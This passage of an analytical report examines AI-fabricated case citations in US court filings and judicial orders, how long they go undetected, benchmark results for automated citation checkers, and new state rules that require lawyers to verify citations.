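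A Boston University experiment is closer to the lawyers' situation. The researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math, then gave them both kinds of task. The warning made students significantly more likely to verify the source summaries but had no significant effect on whether they checked the math. Some students said they trusted AI's mathematical ability, and others said the deliberately tight time limits had kept them from checking. Johnson's explanation is similar, since he knew about the risk with ChatGPT but did not apply that knowledge to a legal plug-in.

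None of these experiments asked practicing lawyers to check case citations. A University of Minnesota study did involve legal tasks, and Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that participants who used AI throughout outperformed a comparison group. But the study examined legal reasoning, and a lawyer whose reasoning benefits from AI could still file an invented case. A direct test of drift would give lawyers a series of AI drafts with planted false citations and record which cases they opened. If drift is real, they should open fewer as the series goes on.

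### How better models can make a weak check look adequate

A lawyer's experience with AI also depends on how often it is wrong. In the Princeton test, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT for documents like those in which courts had found fabrications. Its rate of false citations fell sharply by mid-2024, then partly rebounded with GPT-5.1. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001 for GPT-5.1 compared with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o).

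Lower error rates make spot checks less likely to reveal false citations. The table uses the Princeton rates to show the expected results of a lawyer checking five citations at random, and how often a draft with 20 citations would contain at least one false one. The calculations assume that each citation has the same chance of being false, independently of the others, though real errors probably cluster in some drafts.

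| Model | False citations | Five checks find nothing wrong | A 20-citation draft has a false citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 | About 25% | 24% | Over 99% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 94% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% | 71% | 74% |

A lawyer who checked five citations in each draft from GPT-3.5 would usually have found a false one in the first draft. With the best GPT-4o model, the same lawyer would have a 54 percent chance of finding none in ten drafts, though about two of those drafts would still contain a false citation. Verification drift could therefore begin as a reasonable response to experience, with the lawyer mistaking a run of clean spot checks for evidence that whole drafts are clean.

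The newer models' drafts are also harder to check in full, because they contain more citations and fewer of them are to famous cases. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had later been cited more than 500 times, while the median for GPT-4o fell as low as 105.

These figures describe models from late 2023 to late 2025, and lawyers at the end of 2026 may be using models with different error rates. The rates also leave out false quotations attributed to real authorities, such as the three in *Farris* and nearly all of the 16 in *Fletcher*. A lawyer who only looked up those citations in a database would have found a real source every time.

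## What gets past everyone?

Some fabricated citations get past the drafter, the opponent and the judge, and the court rules before anyone objects. The known examples were all discovered later, so they show how a fabrication can survive that long but not how many remain undiscovered.

### Orders that lawyers drafted

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial court relied on two nonexistent cases when it refused to reopen a divorce. Sufyan Esaam had filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publishing a notice instead of having the papers delivered to her. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 Shahid asked the court to set it aside, saying that she had moved to Texas and that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her.

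*Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the appeals court's opinion, traces the two cases to Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch. Her response opposing Shahid's request cited seven cases, none of which appear to exist. Two of them reappeared in the trial court's order, which Lynch also seems to have drafted. Busy judges often ask a lawyer to write an order for them to sign. The appeals court made no finding about who put the cases in this order.

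Shahid pointed out the two cases when she applied for permission to appeal. The Court of Appeals of Georgia granted it on July 18, 2024 (*Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam*, 2024). She therefore raised the problem less than ten months after she asked to reopen the divorce, and even sooner after the order.

Lynch's appeal brief did not address the point. It cited 15 cases, 11 of them invented or irrelevant, and used one of the invented ones to support a request for attorney's fees. The court fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could, and ordered a new hearing on Shahid's request. Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the trial court's hearing, and without one an appeals court normally presumes that the trial court followed the law. The judges held that the nonexistent cases Shahid had found rebutted that presumption.

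The order would have stood if Shahid had not appealed. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, notes that someone exhausted by a divorce may lack the energy or money to appeal. John Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge and the expert in the headline, predicted more orders like Georgia's, and two appeals decisions from 2026 support his prediction.

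One example is *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a California dispute over custody of a dog, in which Torres's own lawyer drafted the order that cited the fake cases. According to *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*, an account by the law firm AALRR, Torres's lawyer missed the deadline for the opening brief, and the appeals court dismissed the appeal and denied a first motion to reinstate it. Torres first objected to the citations in a second motion, arguing that the order relied on "invented case law". Munoz's lawyer insisted that the cases were "legitimate". The appeals court upheld the order because Torres had forfeited the objection, even though the trial court's ruling rested "in material part" on the fictional cases, according to ABA Journal's *Appeals court upholds trial order citing fake cases*.

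The other is *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, decided in June 2026. The plaintiffs' attorney had drafted the Georgia trial court's faulty order. Berman (2026) reports in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* that the state's Court of Appeals called this "regrettable".

A judge or clerk who writes a ruling normally looks up the cases it relies on, but a judge who signs an order drafted by a lawyer may never open them. The losing side then has the strongest reason to check them.

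### Two rulings drafted in chambers

Judges' own staff can also introduce fabrications. On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in NewJersey issued an opinion containing fabrications in *In re CorMedix*, a lawsuit by a drug company's shareholders. In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the policy of his chambers. The opinion on the docket was an early draft, posted before the usual review.

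CorMedix's lawyers wrote to Neals about the errors on July 22, 22 days after the opinion. In their letter, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025), they said he had misstated the outcomes of three cases, in which the courts had granted motions to dismiss, not denied them, and had attributed numerous quotations to decisions that do not contain them. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and issued a new one on August 19. Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, later asked him for an explanation, noting that the opinion also attributed two statements to the defendants that the cited sources do not contain (Grassley, 2025).

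Someone else may have noticed first. The lawyers' letter mentioned that these and related issues had already come up in another shareholder lawsuit, against Outlook Therapeutics. According to Above the Law, the shareholders in that case had cited the *CorMedix* opinion as persuasive authority. Outlook's lawyers most likely raised the earlier objection, since they had to answer the opinion and so had the usual reason to read it closely. Because of that earlier objection, the detection lag was at most 22 days.

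Both sides in a Mississippi case noticed errors in an order by Judge Henry Wingate within two days. The order, dated July 20, 2025, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, and that the draft was then docketed by mistake. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, attributed four phrases to the law that it does not contain, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. The state consulted the plaintiffs and asked for a correction on July 22, according to the Magnolia Tribune. Wingate replaced the order the next day.

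The replacement order still cited a nonexistent decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. Mississippi Today, a news outlet, publicly questioned the citation before the end of July, at most 11 days after the original order. That October, in a letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) listed four kinds of error in the original order. Neither that list nor Wingate's reply mentioned a nonexistent case. On October 22, 2026, 459 days after the original order, the Fifth Circuit criticized the citation along with the other errors. It threw out the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had since issued and sent the case to a different judge.

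Wingate wrote that drafts in his chambers normally go through several reviews, including cite-checking tools. Either the replacement also skipped those reviews, or the reviewers missed a case that a basic lookup would have exposed. He now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it.

Both judges removed their original rulings from the public docket, saying they did not want anyone to cite them. That also made the errors harder for outsiders to check. The Fifth Circuit said it was "lucky" that Mississippi's lawyers had attached a copy of Wingate's original order to a later motion.

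The parties in both cases had lawyers who could recognize the errors and challenge a judge over them. In a speech the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley worried that the truth might never have come out if a poor or self-represented party had received such an order. That is plausible, but there is no count of faulty rulings in those parties' cases for comparison.

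### Which kinds survive

Nonexistent cases should be the easiest fabrications to catch, because a database lookup exposes them without anyone reading an opinion, but they go undetected if nobody does the lookup. If *q* is the chance that anyone looks up a particular citation, and *e* is the chance that the lookup exposes the problem, the chance that the fabrication goes undetected is 1 − *qe*.

Suppose that looking up a citation always exposes a nonexistent case, but exposes a misstated holding only half the time. If readers look up 30 percent of citations, 70 percent of nonexistent cases and 85 percent of misstated holdings go undetected. If they look up 90 percent, 10 percent of nonexistent cases and 55 percent of misstated holdings do. The gap between the two kinds of fabrication therefore widens as readers check more citations.

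Cases in which the first notice covered only some of the errors offer a rough test. There are at least six:

| Matter | What the first notice identified | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | Two nonexistent cases | A second citation to one of them, and two false quotations |
| *Coomer v. Lindell* | Errors the judge raised at the pretrial conference | A misquotation and a misdescribed case |
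| *Williams v. Honl* | False statements about three real cases | Problems with four more authorities, including a false quotation |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* | One nonexistent case and one false quotation | About half a dozen errors, apparently including another nonexistent case |
| *Shahid v. Esaam* | Two nonexistent cases in the trial court's order | Five more in the response that Lynch had filed earlier |
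| Wingate's order | False parties, facts, declarations and quotations from the law | A nonexistent case |

*Coomer* and *Honl* fit the expected pattern, because the remaining errors concerned real authorities. In the other four matters, the first notice missed at least one citation to a nonexistent case. Shahid was challenging the order, so she had less reason to list the other fake cases in Lynch's response. In the Mississippi case, both sides knew who the parties were and could spot the false names without research, but checking the Fourth Circuit citation required a lookup.

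Most entries in Charlotin's database involve nonexistent cases. Of the 50 entries he dated from January 9 to 23, 2026, which cover lawyers and self-represented litigants in several countries, 47 include at least one invented case. Twenty-one of those 47 also include a false quotation or a misrepresentation. The other three entries contain only false quotations or misrepresentations of real material.

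One explanation is that AI-written filings with false quotations usually contain an invented case as well. Another is that courts notice the invented case first and then find the subtler errors around it. If the second is right, many filings with only misquotations and misstated holdings never reach the database, partly because courts treat them as ordinary bad lawyering. The entries cannot show which explanation is right, since they include only filings that a court wrote about.

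A court may also suspect AI use without checking every citation. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, Charlotin's software flagged hallucinations that the judge had not confirmed, and Charlotin reported several misrepresentations in the same brief. The software may have made mistakes, and one brief can't show how often this happens. Still, someone who read only the judge's decision would not know whether the brief cited a fake case.

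### Why one case in 41,000 is not an error rate

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) reports one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases, or about 0.002 percent, and calls such errors "extraordinarily rare". Clio, which sells AI software to lawyers, compared about 955 recorded US cases involving hallucinations with the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 that appear in Docket Alarm, a database of court dockets.

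Clio gives two important caveats: the 955 cases include only hallucinations that somebody caught, and the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI. The comparison has other problems too. Many lawsuits end before anyone files a brief that cites a case. The 955 are matters, and one matter can contain dozens of false citations. The figure also averages several years, which obscures the steep rise in recorded cases since 2023.

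The rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose, using invented numbers, that only 5 percent of the 40 million cases included a brief with case citations, and that someone used a chatbot for a quarter of those briefs. That leaves 500,000 cases, so 955 recorded problems would be about one per 520 cases. If courts recorded only a tenth of the fabrications, the true rate would be about one per 52 cases, roughly 800 times Clio's rate.

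The recorded total is also still rising as collectors find more decisions. Vaquill AI counted 1,492 US entries in October 2026, or about one for every 27,000 of the same 40 million cases. The increase since the earlier count does not mean that lawyers suddenly became less careful.

Fabrications can be missing from the total even though somebody noticed them. In a secondhand story reported by Clio, a lawyer privately told her opponent that his brief contained hallucinated citations and offered him a chance to fix it. He threatened her with sanctions if she was making it up, then refiled the brief about a week later with the citations corrected and no acknowledgment.

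Experts have offered opinions about how many fabricated citations go undetected, but they haven't measured it. Peter Henderson, one of the Princeton researchers, told Belanger in 2025 that a "few hallucinated citations go overlooked", because the other side usually flags them. He and Browning expected more to go undetected in courts with heavy caseloads and less active opposition. *Shahid* fits that expectation, but well-represented parties can miss fabrications too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the winning side overlooked 21 fabricated quotations in one brief.

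### What two lists can estimate

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many items are missing from two incomplete lists from how much the lists overlap. Suppose one researcher lists 60 decisions about fabricated citations, another lists 40, and 24 decisions appear on both. The second researcher found 24 of the first researcher's 60, or 40 percent. If the second researcher also found 40 percent of all such decisions, the total is about 100, since 40 is 40 percent of 100.

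The total number of decisions is about *n*1 × *n*2 ÷ *m*, where *n*1 and *n*2 are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the overlap. Here that is 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100. The two lists contain 76 different decisions between them, so about 24 are missing from both.

This works only if being on one list does not change a decision's chance of being on the other. Case trackers' lists are often not independent in this way, because trackers copy from each other and follow the same news. Charlotin's database is crowd-sourced, as Zeta's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* points out, and many other counts start from it. If the second researcher in the example copies another 20 decisions from the first list, the second list grows to 60 and the overlap to 44. The estimate falls to about 82, even though there are still 100 decisions. Two lists that specialize in different courts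 overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high.

The warnings on Westlaw and Lexis might be a better pair, if the two publishers look for suspect decisions separately. In June 2026, UNC Law Library found 797 labeled decisions on Westlaw and 889 on Lexis, but it did not report how many were labeled on both. The formula would give a total of about 1,012 if 700 were on both, or about 1,181 if 600 were.

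Either total would still be an estimate of recorded decisions. A decision can appear on these lists only if a court wrote about the problem, so a fabrication that nobody noticed cannot appear on either. In the example with 100 decisions, the lists and the estimate would be the same whether another 50 fabrications had gone unnoticed or another 50,000.

The formula could help estimate missed errors if two people checked the same brief independently. *In re Jackson Hospital* comes close, because the hospital and one of its lenders each filed a list of errors they had found in the same motion, which the judge had also checked. If the hospital had found eight errors and the lender six, with four in common, the formula would give an estimate of 12 errors, including two that both had missed. But the hospital and the lender may have shared their findings, and everyone tends to miss subtle errors,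 so the true number could well be higher.

### What a random audit would take

Researchers could measure the undetected share directly by auditing a random sample of filings and following each docket for a fixed period. They would have to look up every citation and, where the case exists, read the opinion to check the quotations and holdings. Two lawyers could judge each disputed holding separately, since reasonable lawyers may disagree about what a case means.

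The audit would also need a comparison group of briefs from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Lawyers misquoted cases and mistyped citations long before then, and counting every such error as an AI fabrication would exaggerate the problem. The researchers would have to include enough unopposed motions, state court filings and briefs answered by self-represented litigants, where a fabrication seems most likely to go undetected.

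An audit would need a large sample. If 1 percent of briefs contain a fabrication, an audit of 1,000 briefs will find about ten. Suppose opponents or courts had noticed five of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share noticed would run from about 19 to 81 percent, which is too wide to be much use. With 10,000 briefs and 50 of 100 fabrications noticed, the interval would narrow to about 40 to 60 percent.

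Courts could also give opponents more reason to check citations. In a LinkedIn thread that Belanger describes, Dazza Greenwood, who co-chairs an MIT task force on AI in law, suggested that courts pay sanctions money to whoever first reports a fabricated case. Such a bounty would create a record of who first noticed each reported fabrication, which the current collections lack. But it would pay nothing for checking a clean brief, so the number of fabrications in unchecked briefs would remain unknown.

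Nobody appears to have published a random audit of court filings for fabricated citations. The nearest substitutes are reviews that law firms and lawyers did of their own work after a lawyer had been caught. Gordon Rees found one more hallucination, Butler Snow found none, and Shauncey Hunter Ridgeway's review in *Withers* found errors in several filings. None of these reviews covered lawyers who had not been caught.

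## Could automatic checking catch fabrications sooner?

An invented case often goes unnoticed until an opponent has to answer the brief or a judge starts preparing a ruling. Software could look up every citation on the day of filing. In tests, the best systems caught nearly all citations to nonexistent cases. They were less reliable on false quotations and misstated holdings, and they flagged many citations that were correct.

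### What the software has to do

A checking program has to match each citation against a database and compare the case names. It also has to search the decision for the quoted words and judge whether the opinion supports the point in the brief.

CourtListener's free lookup only matches citations. Liu and colleagues note that it does not extract pincites and may fail on a Westlaw or Lexis number even when CourtListener holds the decision. The Princeton team did not test Westlaw's Quick Check or Charlotin's PelAIkan, which both check whole filings, so its results don't show how accurate either is.

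Finding a quotation is mostly a text search, but deciding whether a case supports a point takes judgment. Demir tested ten AI models on a simplified version of that decision. Each model read a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case's holding removed, and chose the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these". The six models that generate text wrongly picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those questions. Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of text, had the lowest rate, at 30 percent, but it also chose "none of these" in 26 percent of the questions that did list the right holding.

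Most of these were cheap models on low reasoning settings, and none of them read the cited case. A program that reads the decision should do better. But a checker that also approved citations because they sound close enough would make the same mistake that lets many misstated holdings get past human readers.

### The Princeton benchmark

Liu and colleagues tested both jobs on 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are statements of a case's holding that language models wrote for an earlier study. The team checked those against Westlaw and found only 42 accurate. Altogether, 1,107 of the benchmark's 4,499 citations contain an error.

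The team ran its tests on 390 of the texts. It tested five models with and without search. With search, a model could take up to 30 steps per text to query CourtListener and the web and read opinions. Without search, it had only the text and what it had learned in training. The team also tested Claude Code, a commercial AI agent, using the newer Opus 4.8 model and the agent's own search tools.

The results use three measures. Recall is the share of errors the software found. Precision is the share of its flags that pointed to an actual error. F1 combines the two, as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

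| Model | Precision with search | Recall with search | F1 with search | Recall without search | F1 without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 55.1% | 30.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 41.1% | 18.6% | 35.1% | 20.7% |
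| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

The paper's abstract gives only GPT-5's recall and F1, but precision can be calculated from them as F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1). The result is 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ 1.138, or 40.8 percent, which matches the full results. About six of every ten GPT-5 flags were therefore false alarms. The recall figures for each kind of error imply that the test texts contained 314 errors and that GPT-5 found 265. At 40.8 percent precision, it must also have raised about 385 false alarms, nearly one per text.

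Search improved every model's recall, but it also caused more false alarms from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B, which lowered their F1. Claude Code had by far the best precision but missed more than a third of the errors.

The next table shows how the team created each kind of error and what share of them the models found with search.

| Kind of error | How the team created it | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Other four models |
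|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Random volume and page in a reporter that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% | 58.1–100% |
| Mismatched name | Name or citation swapped with another real case's | 100% | 83.8% | 49.1–100% |
| Wrong page | Pincite moved to an earlier page of the same decision | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9–50.9% |
| Misquotation | One or two words replaced with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% | 31.0–78.6% |
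| Misstated holding | Holding altered, or a false AI-written holding used | 83.2% | 66.4% | 45.8–60.3% |

The perfect score on nonexistent cases probably overstates how well the software would catch fabrications in real filings. The planted citations look like 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183, which refers to a series that does not exist, so the software can identify them as fake from their form alone. Invented citations in real filings usually name a real reporter, such as 925 F.3d 1339 for *Varghese*. When a lookup for one of those fails, the program still has to determine whether the case is fake or just missing from the database.

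The misquotations in the test may be harder to catch than those in real filings. One changed "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions", while the quotations in cases like *Farris* had no source at all. Scores for catching wrong page citations were low mostly because many free copies of opinions lack the printed page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

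GPT-5 also ran out of steps on 29.5 percent of the texts, often after repeating a search that had already failed. The median text had only two citations, so checking a full brief would take many more steps.

An earlier version of the paper, dated May 4, 2026, gave different figures for GPT-5, with precision at 47.6 percent, recall at 82.8 percent and F1 at 60.5 percent. Liu and colleagues' blog post draws on that version. The largest change between versions is in GPT-5's recall for wrong pages, which rose from 18.2 to 52.8 percent. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and stronger models have appeared since, so neither version shows the best that software can do now.

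### False alarms when fabrications are rare

About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error, far more than a court clerk would expect to see. When errors are rarer, a larger share of the software's flags are false alarms, even if the software works just as well.

Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from the benchmark's original briefs, before planting anything in them. CourtListener's lookup found no match for 2,854, or about 10 percent. Most of the unmatched citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. If a court received 1,000 briefs with 20 citations each, and ten of those briefs contained two invented cases each, the lookup would fail for the 20 invented cases and, at that rate, for about 2,040 genuine ones, so only about one failed lookup in 100 would be a fabrication.

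Better software can search further when a lookup fails, before flagging the citation. When CourtListener had no match for 2006 WL 644442, GPT-5 found another court document that cited the same case and classified the case as real. Among the test texts' genuine citations that the lookup can't find, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 percent, GPT-5 25 percent and Claude Code 10.9 percent. At GPT-5's rate, the court in the example would get about 510 false alarms along with its 20 fabrications, and at Claude Code's rate about 220. Flags on quotations and holdings would add to those totals.

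If a clerk needs five minutes to clear each false alarm, clearing all 510 would take more than 42 hours. Checking all 20,000 citations by hand would take much longer, but clerks don't do that now, so clearing false alarms would still be new work. A clerk who finds nothing wrong with the first 25 flagged citations may also stop taking the flags seriously. A full commercial database should produce fewer failed lookups, though the benchmark does not measure how many fewer.

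### Where a check could go

A false alarm is easiest to resolve when the person who sees it has already read the case, which is one reason to run the check early. The table shows roughly how long a nonexistent case would go undetected if somebody ran the software promptly and acted on the result. For comparison, the median lag in the fourteen dated matters was 8 days when another party detected the fabrication and at least 22 days when a court did.

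| Point of the check | Likely lag | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | None, because the citation is never filed | The filing lawyer or client |
| At electronic filing | Less than a day | The court, or filers through fees |
| On receipt by the opponent | About a day | The opponent's client |
| In chambers, as each brief arrives | About a day | The court |

An automatic check before the lawyer signs the filing would save everyone else the most work. But the lawyers in the recorded cases skipped the checks they already had, so they might skip an optional tool too.

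A check built into the electronic filing system would run whether or not the lawyer had verified the citations. In their blog post, Liu and colleagues suggest that courts explore screening at or before filing, and mention AI tools from Stanford and Los Angeles County that screen default judgments for defects. A warning would be safer than an automatic rejection, because the system will fail to find some genuine decisions, and a brief rejected for that reason could miss a deadline.

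But a private warning to the filer could backfire. A filer who sees that a lookup has failed could substitute a real case that does not support the point, as the lawyer did in *Lnu v. Blanche*. The brief would then pass the lookup, and somebody would have to read the opinion to find the problem. Sending the same report to the opponent and the judge would make that substitution riskier.

Opponents could run an automatic citation check as soon as a brief arrives instead of waiting until they write their response. Software would also check the citations for points that nobody disputes. In *Montes*, a lookup could have exposed the invented case in the complaint's footnote on the first day instead of the sixtieth or later. But the opponent's client, who did nothing wrong, would pay for every check, and nobody would check unopposed motions.

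A court that checks each brief when it is filed would cover both sides' filings, including unopposed motions. In *Withers*, this check could have revealed the city's first invented case up to 35 days sooner. Chambers could also run the software on their own drafts, including orders like Judge Wingate's.

Checking citations requires access to the cases. Commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query, according to Liu and colleagues, and free ones are incomplete. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one Canadian tribunal expected a litigant to confirm AI citations with "a simple search" there. But CanLII does not allow automated access by AI agents, so a free checking program could not use it.

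### Rules that require lawyers to verify

Courts and legislatures have mostly tried to have citations checked before lawyers sign a filing. The Fifth Circuit's proposed certificate on AI use and human review would at least have made lawyers think about verification each time they filed. One objection, published in The Texas Lawbook, was that it might lead to "satellite litigation", meaning disputes about the certificate itself.

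The Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed rule on AI use in June 2024, according to King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024). In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court warned that "I used AI" would not excuse misconduct. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, called the decision a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*.

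A certificate might not have stopped the *Fletcher* brief, which reached the same court the following year. The judges did not believe Heather Hersh's account of how she had used AI, so she might have signed an untrue certificate. But an untrue certificate would have given them a simpler basis for sanctions.

Under Florida's 2026 amendment, anyone who signs a filing, including a self-represented litigant, represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", whether or not they used AI. The Florida Supreme Court adopted the amendment mainly to replace differing local orders on AI disclosure and certification, and barred lower courts from imposing such requirements. Within days, the Eighteenth Judicial Circuit issued *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026), which rescinded the circuit's own order.

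A uniform rule is easier to follow, and this one covers false citations from any source. It is also strict, because the signer vouches for the grounds of the filing only "to the best of" their knowledge, while the new promise about citations has no such qualification. A mistyped volume number could therefore breach it, although the court can choose not to impose a sanction. The rule leaves some doubt about whether a real case with a misstated holding counts as "accurately cited".

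The Supreme Court of Texas addressed that gap in its *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026). Under the proposal, the signer of a filing would represent that they had verified its accuracy, including that its "citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The court expected the rule to take effect on October 1, 2026, after a comment period. A comment in the proposal excludes disputes about how to interpret existing authorities. That protects ordinary legal argument, but a lawyer caught with an invented holding may claim to have interpreted the case differently. The proposal also requires judges to presume good faith, and to try lesser sanctions before striking a filing or dismissing a case unless they explain why lesser sanctions would not be enough.

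California went further and made verification a personal duty in *Senate Bill No. 574* (2026), which the governor approved on September 30, 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification* describes the bill's text in late August, after the last day for floor amendments. That text bars any citation that an attorney responsible for submitting the filing "has not personally verified", whether or not AI supplied it. Lawyers must also tell the court when they use generative AI.

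The personal duty is meant to prevent a common failure in the recorded cases, in which the signer trusted whoever wrote the draft. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel objected to an earlier version because the signing attorney could no longer leave cite-checking to junior staff, which could raise clients' legal fees. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) warned that the January version might also burden courts with extra motions and sanctions proceedings. The duty is part of the state's counterpart to Rule 11 and has the same 21-day window for withdrawing a challenged paper, so the collections will miss some violations.

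The State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty in its ethics rules. Its *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment explaining that candor includes verifying that each authority exists and that the lawyer has not misstated it or taken it out of context. Midpage, a legal AI company, supported the duty but objected that the comment singles out AI. It argued that the duty already exists and that rule comments, which are hard to amend, should not depend on a particular technology.

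It is too early to measure these rules' effects. Florida's has been in force for less than six months, and California's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Comparing random samples of briefs from before and after each start date would show whether lawyers had filed fewer fabricated citations. Counting sanctions would be a poor test, because a clearer rule may lead judges to punish more of the fabrications they find.

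### Would mandatory hyperlinks help?

A court could also require filers to link every citation to a copy of the decision. A drafter would have to find each case to link it, and a clerk or opponent could open it with one click. The filing system could test the links automatically, without AI. Unlike a false signed promise, a missing or broken link would be visible to everyone on the day of filing.

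A working link may lead to the wrong case, because an invented case can carry a real one's citation, as *Petersen* did in *Mata*. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case in a court opinion to the real case with the same citation. If software adds the links, the drafter may never open the decisions. An automatic checker would need to compare case names as well as citations, and a person would still have to check the quotations and holdings.

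Links to Westlaw or Lexis are also of little use to people without a subscription, and some real decisions have no free copy. A workable rule could let the filer attach the opinion when there is no free copy, as long as the attachment comes from a database or the issuing court and not from a chatbot, as it did in *Mata*.
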